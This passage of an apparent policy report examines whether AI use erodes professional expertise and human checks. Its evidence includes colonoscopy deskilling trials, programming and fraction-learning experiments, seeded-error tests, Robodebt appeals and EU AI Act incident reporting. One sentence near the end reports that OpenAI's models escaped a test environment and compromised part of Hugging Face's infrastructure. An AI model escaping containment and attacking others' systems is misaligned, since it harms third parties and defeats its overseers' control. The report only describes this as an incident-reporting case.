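Green and colleagues' own figures have the same weakness. Their two models forecast a supply of 129,000 and 151,000 family physicians in 2020. They calculated a need for 95,600, assuming that each physician looks after 1,200 people. If each could look after only 800, the need would be 143,400, and the lower supply forecast would become a shortage. In a follow-up paper, *Excess, Shortage, or Sufficient Physician Workforce* (2005), Dodoo, Phillips and colleagues concluded that such predictions are unreliable until there is more agreement on what physicians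 must do.

AI makes this problem worse because it can change how much work each expert gets through and which work needs an expert. One of the 1988 forecasts explicitly assumed no major changes in technology, which would be an unreasonable assumption for law or software today. A regulator can therefore trust a forecast that a profession will have 12% fewer experts much more than a forecast that it will have 12% fewer than it needs. The regulator could sensibly publish the first as a forecast and the second only as a set of scenarios, each with its assumed workload per expert.

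### What would settle the size of the lag

For most AI-exposed occupations, the two most important inputs are guesses: how long people take to become competent and when they leave. A professional body could measure both by following everyone who enters in a given year and recording when each person first meets a fixed standard without help, and when and why they leave. The FAA comes close, because it certifies air traffic controllers for each position they work and tracks training failures and retirements. A law firm's promotion dates are a poor substitute for a fixed standard, because the firm can promote people sooner when it is short of senior lawyers.

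To find out whether AI changes the time to competence, the professional body would need to give the same tests to people who started before and after AI systems took over the beginners' work. Ten years is too long to wait for an early warning, so the body could test both groups two and five years after they started, on skills that earlier cohorts needed before they became experts. If the newer cohort reached the same level a year or two sooner, the lag would be shorter than the older cohorts suggest. If it took longer or never reached that level, the number of experts could start to fall before the smaller cohorts reached year 10.

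Records of exits must distinguish people who change employer from people who leave the occupation, since only people who leave reduce the number of experts. The records must also include each person's years of experience, because losing 100 trainees reduces the number of experts years later, while losing 100 people with twenty years' experience reduces it immediately. The controllers' retirements show that exit rates can change within two years, so the professional body would have to update the rates annually.

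## Does working with AI weaken people's skill without it?

The forecasts of expert numbers count everyone with ten years' experience as an expert. If people spend those ten years working with AI, some of them may not deserve the title. This could happen in three ways, each with a different remedy:

- **Losing a skill.** An experienced doctor stops practising something and gets worse at it. She needs practice to recover.
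- **Never acquiring it.** A trainee lets the AI system do the work that earlier trainees learned from. He needs the training he missed, and a refresher course won't provide it.
- **Trying less hard.** Someone who still has the skill looks less carefully because the AI system usually catches things. Their performance should recover soon after they stop expecting help.

Several randomised experiments have found that people learn less when AI does a task for them. It is much less clear whether experienced professionals lose skills they already have. The most direct evidence, from colonoscopy, is contradictory.

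### Two colonoscopy studies with different results

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and removes polyps, which are growths that might turn into cancer. The usual measure of how well a doctor searches is the share of examinations in which that doctor finds at least one adenoma, a precancerous polyp. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that each 1% increase in this rate goes with a 3% lower risk of bowel cancer after the examination. The AI systems in these studies analyse the video live and mark anything that looks like a polyp.

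*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. A trial at the centres switched the AI on or off according to the date, so doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of their unaided colonoscopies in the three months after.

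*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 Norwegian doctors who worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The doctors did 5,013 examinations, 3,274 of them unaided, and their unaided detection did not change significantly.

| | Poland | Norway, experienced | Norway, inexperienced |
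|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| Unaided examinations, before and after | 795 and 648 | 1,075 and 1,045 | 678 and 476 |
| What counts as a find | Adenoma or cancer | Polyp of 5 mm or more | Polyp of 5 mm or more |
| When the later unaided examinations took place | While doctors used AI on other days | After they stopped using AI | After they stopped using AI |
| Unaided rate before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
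| Rate with AI | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Unaided rate afterwards | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced Norwegian doctors seem to have improved, but the three with the lowest starting rates did very few examinations in the last phase. The improvement almost disappears once the analysis adjusts for differences between doctors.

The Polish doctors are unlikely to have forgotten how to find adenomas. They had almost 28 years' experience on average and did an average of at most about 60 examinations each with AI. That figure includes the first 100 at each centre, which the researchers left out of the analysis.

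Reduced effort is a more plausible explanation. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI become less motivated and focused without it. They cite one experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

The patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see people from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first. If the new patients had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors looked less carefully, detection should have fallen both with and without AI, and it did. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before AI was introduced, though that difference could be due to chance.

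In the same months, the rate with AI was 13% higher than without it, not far from the 20% gain that Zhang and colleagues report from 28 randomised trials. So the Polish results could reflect the ordinary benefit of AI in patients with fewer adenomas to find, rather than a loss of skill. The fall persisted after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come. They also had no data on how long doctors spent looking, which could have affected detection a lot, as Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

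The Norwegian study could have missed a real effect for two reasons. Its unaided examinations took place after doctors had stopped using AI, so a temporary loss of effort may already have worn off. Pedersen and colleagues suggest this explains the different results. The study's measure also leaves out polyps smaller than 5 mm, and AI mostly helps doctors find very small ones. If doctors stop looking for those themselves, the Norwegian figures wouldn't show it.

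The experienced Norwegian doctors also detected no more polyps with AI than without it, and some doctors found its sound signal disturbing. People who get little help from a system have little reason to depend on it. The inexperienced doctors were still learning during the about 17 months between the first and last phases, and the study had no comparison group of trainees who never used AI, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss of skill.

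Sample size explains less of the disagreement. If every examination were independent, the experienced Norwegian group would have had about a 90% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one, but the inexperienced group only about 60%.

A third study, described in *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), is more reassuring. Over three years, 53 endoscopists did 4,712 colonoscopies, some with AI and some without. The doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving at it without AI, and the others showed no significant change. But three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, so they might have improved more if they had never used AI.

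The evidence from colonoscopy therefore doesn't establish that AI causes lasting deskilling. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review that includes the Polish study but not the Norwegian one, treats even the Polish result as a signal that needs testing. This reassurance doesn't extend to all professions, however. A doctor using these systems still steers the camera and watches the screen, so she gets some practice at every examination, whereas a programmer who hands a whole task to an AI agent may get no practice at all.

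### What pilots kept and what they lost

In 1983 Bainbridge argued that skills deteriorate when people don't use them, so an experienced operator who spends years monitoring an automated process may become an inexperienced one. The operator also has to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when the job requires more skill than usual. She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or at least having them practise on a simulator, though she warned that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of.

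Manual and mental skills may not fade equally when people rely on automation. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues published a test of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand and scan the instruments fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally handled, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument.

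A study of 16 pilots cannot establish a general rule, and it compared pilots' skills at one time instead of tracking their decline. But it suggests that regulators should be careful about which skill they test. After years of using AI, a lawyer might still write good clauses but have trouble deciding which clauses a contract needs, and a drafting test would miss this problem.

### Learning a skill with AI

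The evidence is stronger for people who are learning something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Afterwards everyone took a quiz without AI.

Programmers who used an AI assistant scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz than those who worked unaided. That is about 15% of the marks, although the paper gives 17%. The AI group wasn't significantly faster either, because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need to check AI-written code. The unaided programmers had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves.

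More than half of the participants had at least seven years' coding experience, and the gap appeared at every level of experience. Still, the quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered a month later. Some of the lost learning may not matter if people can look up what they didn't learn.

How people used the assistant seems to have made a large difference:

| Use of AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
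|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Repeatedly asked AI to fix or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the more motivated ones may have asked better questions. But the pattern makes sense, because people who asked about concepts still had to write the code themselves. They took only two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything.

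Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, participants solved 12 fraction problems, some with help from GPT-5 and some without. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The AI group solved 57% of these and the control group 74%.

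That gap is probably too large. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who couldn't do fractions could pass this test by copying the AI's answers. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI was available, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, the gap was 76% against 89%.

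People who had used AI were also more likely to skip a problem, although in the second experiment this difference could have been due to chance. Participants lost no money by skipping or answering wrongly, so skipping suggests they didn't want to make the effort. The AI group had used AI for only about ten minutes, so they are unlikely to have forgotten how to add fractions. The result therefore looks like reduced effort plus some missed practice, since the control group had just worked through the earlier problems unaided. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether the effect lasted even a few hours.

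In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and these participants solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. But those who had AI and didn't use it solved 89%, probably because they were already better at fractions or more determined. Similar differences may also partly explain why people who asked for hints did better than those who asked for answers.

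Liu and colleagues cite two longer studies with similar results. In a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues, high school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it, though a version that worked more like a tutor reduced the harm. In an experiment by Barcaui, undergraduates showed lasting losses after doing coursework with AI.

AI can help some people learn, though. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, looked for signs of AI use in the practice records of competitive programmers, such as solving problems at the first attempt more often and making fewer quick corrections. Among newer programmers who reached the ICPC, a university contest that bans AI, those who had shifted further towards this pattern tended to do better. This doesn't mean that AI helps the average learner, because, as Yao suggests, the qualifying rounds probably filter out people who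 let AI replace their practice. If so, two programmers can produce the same work with AI even though only one of them could qualify without it.

### Measuring skill with the AI switched off

One way to measure unaided skill is AI-off sampling, in which people do a small, randomly chosen share of their normal work without AI. The Polish centres used a good method for this, automatically switching AI on or off by date so that doctors couldn't keep it on for patients they expected to be difficult.

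A quality registry can collect the results with little effort. Norway's Gastronet records the details of colonoscopies across the country, including whether the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, why the patient came and how clean the bowel was. Pedersen and colleagues used these records for their trial. Gastronet counts polyps instead of adenomas partly because counting polyps needs no laboratory result. To track unaided skill, a registry must also record whether AI was on.

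Small samples will miss most changes. The number of examinations needed in each period is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the detection rate before and p₂ the rate after. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a fall from 28% to 22%, the formula gives:

n = 7.84 × (0.2016 + 0.1716) / 0.0036 ≈ 810

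A fall of half that size, from 28% to 25%, would take about 3,400 examinations in each period.

One doctor does too few examinations without AI to supply these numbers. If a doctor does 500 colonoscopies a year and AI is off for one in ten, that gives 50 unaided examinations, so a regulator would need to pool results from about 17 doctors to get the 810 needed. Even with 200 unaided examinations a year, comparing one doctor's results across two years would detect a six-point fall less than a third of the time. AI-off sampling can therefore warn of declining skill across a hospital group or a profession, but it would be unfair to judge an individual doctor by it.

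The formula also assumes that all examinations are independent, but some doctors will lose more skill than others. If these differences accounted for just 1% of the variation in results, and each doctor contributed 50 examinations, the number needed would rise by about half, to 1,200. It is therefore better to include more doctors and take fewer examinations from each.

The Polish result is so hard to interpret because patients change over time, and more data won't solve that problem. A regulator could adjust for the patient details in the registry and compare the trend with clinics that don't use AI yet, but such clinics are getting harder to find. Once a whole profession has adopted AI, nobody can measure how well its members worked before. Professions that expect to adopt AI soon should record their unaided performance now.

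Recertification exams without AI are the other main option. Everyone gets comparable questions, so changes in patients or clients don't affect the result, and no patient is at risk. But people can revise for an exam and try harder than they do in everyday work, so it measures what they can do rather than their usual performance, which AI-off sampling measures. If exam scores hold steady while unaided performance at work falls, people are probably trying less hard. If both fall among experienced staff, those staff are probably losing skill. If only recent entrants do worse than earlier entrants did at the same stage, they may never have learned the skill.

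The exam needs close supervision. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. The researchers solved this by moving to a platform where they could record participants' screens.

Regulators should also compare exam scores with scores from earlier exams, not with scores on AI-assisted work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a pilot in which students scored much higher on assignments with AI available than in supervised exams without it. The assignments and exams also differed in format, timing and how much was at stake, so the gap didn't show how much AI had harmed learning, and it might have existed before ChatGPT.

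### Is it ethical to switch off a helpful tool?

AI-off sampling leaves some patients without the AI's help, so the harm it does depends on how much the AI helps. In colonoscopy, for example, doctors might find adenomas in 28% of patients without AI, and AI might raise that rate by a relative 20%, the average in the trials. Doctors would then find adenomas in about 45 fewer patients in 810 examinations without AI than in the same number with it.

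Most of these adenomas would be very small, and some would never become dangerous. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI in colonoscopy reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it. AI also leads doctors to remove more harmless growths. Zhou reports that the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against the technology in 2025. While experts are this unsure, switching AI off for some patients is easy to defend. The Polish trial didn't need patients' consent, because both kinds of examination were routine care.

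Breast screening is a harder case. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, according to Sánchez. AI support also reduced the work of reading the images by 44%. Going back to unaided reading for a sample of women would probably delay some diagnoses, and a hospital that had reduced its staff might not have enough people to do it.

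Doctors or lawyers who read images or documents could record their own answer before seeing the AI's, so they would still have its help with the final decision. But people who know the AI will check their work may look less carefully, as in the mammography experiment. If they are instead tested without AI on old cases with known outcomes, they can't rely on it and no patient depends on their answer, although they then know they are being tested.

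Never switching the AI off is also risky. If a hospital's system fails, patients will depend on the doctors' unaided skill, and the hospital won't know how much of it remains. Measuring that skill seems to justify switching the AI off for a small, planned sample of cases, as long as the hospital tells patients about it and leaves the AI on for those at highest risk.

### A trial of taking the AI away

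To find out whether AI causes lasting deskilling, researchers could recruit several hundred clinicians who have used AI for at least a year and randomly assign half to stop using it for six months. The other half would keep using it except on randomly chosen days. Researchers would compare the two groups' unaided work over the same months, so that changes in the mix of patients over time would not bias the comparison.

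The timing of any difference would help to identify the cause. If the clinicians who gave up AI did better within a few days, they had probably been trying less hard. If they did better only after months of practice, they had probably lost skill and were rebuilding it. If the two groups never differed, either AI had done no harm or it had done harm that six months of practice could not repair. Only a record of unaided performance from before AI, or a comparison with similar clinicians who never used it, could distinguish these two possibilities.

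Detecting a three-point difference would take at least 3,400 unaided examinations in each group, and more after accounting for differences between clinicians. The Norwegian trial had 13 doctors and took three and a half years. A larger trial would need many hospitals and probably a national registry.

Trainees need a different trial, because they have no earlier skill to recover. Researchers could randomly assign them to spend their first year learning without AI, with AI, or with AI only after making their own attempt, then give all three groups the same AI-free tests at the end of that year and again two years later. The third group would help show whether the benefit of asking for hints comes from the method or from the kind of person who chooses it.

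## Do overrides, escalations and near misses reveal weakening human checks?

Most organisations that use AI can already record how their staff respond to its output, which is cheaper than testing people's unaided performance. Three rates matter:

- **Override rate:** the share of AI outputs that a reviewer changes or rejects.
- **Escalation rate:** the share of cases that someone passes to a more senior or specialised person because something seems wrong.
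- **Catch rate:** the share of the AI system's errors that reviewers detect.

An ordinary log is enough to calculate the first two. The catch rate is harder to calculate because it depends on how many errors the reviewers missed, and unnoticed errors don't appear in the log.

Suppose reviewers check 10,000 AI outputs a year. The AI system errs in 5% of cases and the reviewers catch 80% of its errors, so they catch 400 and miss 100. A few years later, a better system errs in 2% of cases, but the reviewers catch only half of its errors, so they catch 100 and miss 100. Overrides have fallen by three quarters, but just as many errors reach clients as before. If the reviewers had kept catching 80%, they would have missed only 40.

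The same fall in overrides could also have had a harmless cause or a much worse one:

| What changed | AI error rate | Catch rate | Overrides | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 80% | 400 | 100 |
| Only the AI system improved | 1.25% | 80% | 100 | 25 |
| AI improved, reviewers got worse | 2% | 50% | 100 | 100 |
| Only the reviewers got worse | 5% | 20% | 100 | 400 |

A regulator who sees only the overrides cannot tell the last three rows apart. Real logs are even harder to interpret, because reviewers sometimes override correct outputs.

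Escalation rates are just as ambiguous. They may fall because AI helps juniors settle more cases themselves, because juniors no longer notice when something is wrong, or because too few senior people are left to help. They may rise because the AI system handles the easy cases and leaves the hard ones to people.

Comparing reviewers with each other is more informative. If a hospital assigns cases at random, every reviewer faces the same rate of AI errors. When one reviewer overrides 4% of outputs and another 1%, either the first is changing correct outputs or the second is missing errors, and a third person can check a sample of their cases to find out which. This method fails if all the reviewers get worse together.

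### Planting known errors

A seeded-error test places known errors among real cases and counts how many the reviewers find. If reviewers catch 100 of 200 errors planted in the later year of the example, their catch rate is 50%. They also caught 100 real errors, so the AI system probably made about 200, and about 100 got through. Unlike the override rate, this test distinguishes a better AI system from weaker reviewers.

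A small test can detect a large decline in the catch rate. By the sample-size formula used for colonoscopies, detecting a fall from 80% to 50% takes fewer than 40 planted errors in each period, but detecting a fall from 80% to 70% takes almost 300.

The planted errors have to be as hard to spot as the real ones. If reviewers catch 100 real errors and 50% of the planted ones, the estimate is that they missed another 100 real errors. But if they catch only 30% of real errors, they actually missed about 233.

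Planting errors also makes errors more common, which can make people better at finding them. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A test with many planted errors could therefore overstate how many errors reviewers catch in their normal work. A better AI system may also lower the catch rate by making errors rarer, even if no reviewer has lost any skill.

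Planting errors of the same difficulty every year would show whether the reviewers have changed. It would also help to plant copies of the current system's recent mistakes to measure how well the check works now, because the mistakes that remain in a better system may be harder to see.

Airport security has used seeded tests for years. Software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, records whether the screener reacts, and then tells them it was a test. In Britain's breast screening programme, the staff who read mammograms regularly assess sets of old ones whose outcomes are known. Both schemes test people who read images themselves rather than review AI output, but a hospital could test that review in much the same way, as long as its software removed every planted error before anyone acted on it.

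The alternative is to recheck a sample of approved cases. American laboratories that examine cervical smears must re-examine at least 10% of the slides they judged negative. Rechecking finds real errors, so nobody has to invent realistic ones, but it takes far more work. In the later year of the example, a second review of 500 approved cases would find only about five missed errors.

### How often people catch wrong advice

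In most experiments with deliberately wrong AI advice, people catch few of the errors. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Expertise helped, which supports Lovett's argument that good checking takes deep knowledge, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

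Other experiments found smaller effects. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians diagnosed 73% of cases correctly on their own and about 62% with a deliberately biased AI model, and explanations of the model's reasoning didn't significantly help. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 physicians in Pakistan used advice from a language model. Those who got only sound advice scored 85% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who got wrong advice in half the cases scored 73%, though all had taken a course on AI.

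Pilots also fail to notice when older automation is wrong. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies with error rates of around 55%, even though the pilots had the information they needed to catch the automation's mistakes.

All these experiments tested people once, so they show that human checks are weak but not that the checks are weakening. They also used invented or selected cases, often with far more wrong advice than a good AI system would give. To detect a decline, a regulator would need to repeat the same kind of test on the same profession over several years.

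### Does a human check still help?

Reviewers who miss half of the errors may still be useful, depending on how often they make correct outputs wrong. In the later year of the example, the AI system gets 9,800 cases right. If reviewers wrongly change 1% of those, they introduce 98 errors while removing 100, so the check barely reduces the total number of errors. If the system then improves until it errs in 0.5% of cases, equally skilled reviewers remove 25 errors and introduce about 100, so the check does more harm than good.

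In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two would have done alone. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI system, but to make the results worse when the AI system was better.

AI systems have improved a lot since those experiments. In 2025, OpenAI built HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, and asked physicians to improve on answers written by its models. The physicians could improve the answers of models from September 2024 but not those of models from April 2025. OpenAI has an interest in that result, and writing one answer is a small part of medical care, but the models of late 2026 are much better than those of April 2025.

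Nora Eisemann and colleagues (2025) studied breast screening of about 463,000 women in Germany. An AI system tagged some mammograms as normal and warned radiologists who were about to dismiss a suspicious one. Its warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses, far more than the 20 cancers that radiologists found in mammograms it had tagged as normal. However, radiologists may have looked less carefully at images with that tag. Radiologists decided which women to recall, so the study doesn't show how many false alarms the system would have caused on its own.

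In the Swedish screening trial, most mammograms in the AI group had one human reader instead of two. According to results published in January 2026, 1.55 women per 1,000 in that group were diagnosed with cancer between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the group with standard screening. The trial suggests that AI can replace the second reader, but it does not show whether AI could replace both.

The best reason to keep human checks is that average accuracy is a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters. An AI system can make the same mistake in thousands of cases at once, and a person who notices the pattern can stop all of them. People can also learn things that are not in the file, such as that a patient has stopped taking a drug. And somebody has to be able to take over if the system fails or an attacker tampers with it.

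These are reasons to keep some experts, but they don't justify having a person approve every output. Where a trial shows that routine review adds nothing, it would be better to drop it and use the experts' time for random audits, unusual cases and appeals. To test this, a hospital could log both the AI system's original output and the reviewer's decision, then compare them with what later proved correct. This would show what share of the system's errors reviewers caught and how many errors they introduced. The method works where the correct answer becomes known within months, which often doesn't happen in law or auditing.

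### What the oil industry counts since Texas City

An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180. The refinery's recorded injury rate for 2004 was the lowest in its history, according to the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the accident. That rate mostly covers falls and cuts, not process safety.

The refinery had better warnings. The Board found that the vent stack involved had released flammable material in eight earlier serious incidents, and that most start-ups of the unit had produced too much liquid in its distillation tower. BP didn't investigate them. Operators had come to see high liquid levels as normal because nothing had exploded.

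At the Board's urging, the American Petroleum Institute published a standard in 2010 that sorts process-safety events into four tiers. The table adds a possible equivalent for human review of AI.

| Tier | In a refinery | In human review of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A large or harmful leak | An AI error gets through and seriously harms someone |
| 2 | A smaller leak | An AI error gets through and does minor harm |
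| 3 | A relief valve opens or a process exceeds its safe limits | A reviewer approves an error, but somebody stops it later |
| 4 | Overdue inspections, incomplete training | A low catch rate for planted errors, missed practice without AI |

Tier 1 events are too rare at most sites to show a trend, while the lower tiers produce enough data to compare one year with the next. But managers can improve Tier 4 figures without making anything safer, for example by planting errors that are easier for reviewers to catch, so someone outside the organisation should choose the errors.

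### Near-miss reports from aviation

Pilots and controllers can report near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the American aviation regulator since 1976. NASA removes names before it shares the reports, and the regulator generally doesn't punish people who promptly report an unintentional violation. These protections encourage people to report mistakes they might otherwise hide, such as misreading an instruction and noticing just in time.

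The reports help reveal new hazards and how they arise, but NASA warns that they cannot show how often something happens. If reports about an autopilot rise from 100 to 150 a year, the autopilot may be causing more trouble, or pilots may have heard about the problem and become more willing to report it. Reports of drug side effects have the same weakness.

People can report only the AI errors they notice, so if a hospital's doctors get worse at spotting them, they will also report fewer near misses. The figures would then seem to improve as the checks weakened. Reports from people later in the process, such as a pharmacist who stops a wrong prescription that a doctor has approved, are more useful because they don't depend on the original reviewer noticing the error.

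### Robodebt and the appeals that nobody acted on

When nobody inside an organisation catches errors, the people harmed may complain or appeal. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how informative these appeals can be, and how easily a government can ignore them. Between 2015 and 2019, the scheme used simple automation, not modern AI, to compare welfare recipients' reported income with their tax records, and demanded repayment from people who seemed to have been overpaid.

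The central mistake was spreading a year's income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. The calculation counted A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing, so she appeared to owe money. Staff had previously done more to check such mismatches, but the scheme left it to recipients to prove the calculation wrong, sometimes with payslips from years before.

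In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. Other tribunal members reached similar conclusions. The government didn't challenge the rulings in a higher forum, where they would have become public, and it kept using the method. It did not concede in court until November 2019. By then it had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

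Counting appeals would not have revealed this, because most people who got a demand never appealed. The reasons for the rulings mattered more than their number, since one ruling that the method was unlawful applied to every debt calculated that way. A regulator of automated decisions could therefore require organisations to report every appeal won because of a flaw in the method, and to explain within a fixed time why they are still using it.

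Complaints can give a similar warning, but people may not describe the cause in technical terms. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Designing Paths Forward* (2025), Erie Meyer of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said the bureau had found problems with banks' chatbots by searching complaints for the word "human". Customers mostly wrote that they couldn't reach a human, without mentioning a chatbot.

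### What AI incident databases catch

AI incident databases include failures of human checks. Hoffmann lists "failures of human oversight" as one of six ways AI causes harm, and the AI Incident Database accepts near misses. But the database depends on journalists, and Hoffmann warns that it therefore overrepresents dramatic or topical events. News outlets won't report small failures, such as a reviewer approving a slightly wrong contract.

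Even harms to workers are hard to find in these databases. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, downloaded all 721 incidents in the AI Incident Database in August 2024. The database had no filter for workers, so he searched for words such as "hiring" and "workplace", then read the results and kept 57 incidents. He left out harms that had not yet happened, which is reasonable for a study of incidents but rules out slow-onset harm.

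The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to group news reports into incidents. Ledford found 600 American incidents in it that affected workers, and the monitor had marked 35% of them as future threats, compared with 25% of all its incidents. Entries marked this way look closer to an early warning, but a rise in them could mean only that newspapers are writing more about AI and jobs. Neither database records how many AI outputs people reviewed, so a catch rate can't be calculated from either.

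### What the EU's AI Act would catch

The EU's AI Act avoids the dependence on journalists by requiring companies to report. For "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in medical devices or hiring, Article 72 requires providers (the companies that supply the systems) to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform in use. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to national authorities. One purpose of this reporting is to "detect risks early", according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025).

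In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk AI, including those on human oversight. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation did not postpone the chapter containing Articles 72 and 73. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* treats these articles as applying since 2 August 2026 to AI in many regulated products. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk are among those postponed, so it is unclear how authorities could enforce the two articles' duties before those rules apply.

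The high-risk rules will cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the new dates, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A hospital group could therefore use an older AI system for years without these rules applying, while its staff lose the ability to check it.

Even in full force, Article 73 would miss gradual loss of skill. According to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*, the draft guidance covers deaths, serious harm to people's health, permanent disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and major damage to property or the environment that an AI system has caused or might cause. The form in the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) has fields for the date of the incident and the date and time of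 detection. A fall in radiologists' catch rate from 80% to 50% over eight years has no single date. The provider might not know about the fall, because the radiologists work for the hospital. Authorities would hear only about the patients who were eventually harmed, one at a time.

Incident reporting works better for sudden events than for slow-onset harms. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the incident. But Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, warns that companies may not have to report even similar events in future.

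Article 72 is more promising because it covers performance over a system's whole life, whether or not an accident occurs. A provider could collect override rates from every hospital that uses its system. But as in the worked example, a falling rate alone wouldn't show whether the system had improved or staff were checking it less carefully, and the provider would have an incentive to conclude that its product had improved.

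The Act also requires organisations to assign oversight to competent people, but it doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors those people catch. The July amendment softened a related duty on AI literacy, so companies need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of it. *The oversight paradox* argues that the law should instead require a demonstrated ability to override the system. A seeded-error test could demonstrate that ability.

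The Commission must publish guidance on Article 72, with a voluntary template for monitoring plans, by 2 September 2027. It could use the template to ask providers for the share of planted errors that reviewers caught and the number of correct outputs they changed, alongside override rates. Providers would need hospitals' help to collect these figures, so hospitals would have to agree to the tests when they buy the system.

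## How can an organisation's loss of knowledge be measured?

A hospital's staff might still catch most AI errors while the hospital loses the ability to run a service without the AI system. That ability is part of its institutional knowledge, which is what an organisation can do because of its people, routines and records together. This knowledge includes unwritten details, such as which alarm the night staff can safely ignore.

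An organisation can lose this knowledge while its headcount and documents stay the same. Suppose the two people who handle flood claims leave an insurer's ten-person claims team, and the insurer hires two good replacements. The team's manual gives the wrong method for houses built on clay. The two who left always worked around the error but never corrected it, so the insurer will discover it after the next flood. An age pyramid wouldn't show the problem if the replacements were as experienced as the people who left.

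An organisation that uses AI can lose knowledge even if nobody leaves. If an AI system handles every flood claim for five years, the ten people who used to handle them may no longer remember how.

### Fogbank

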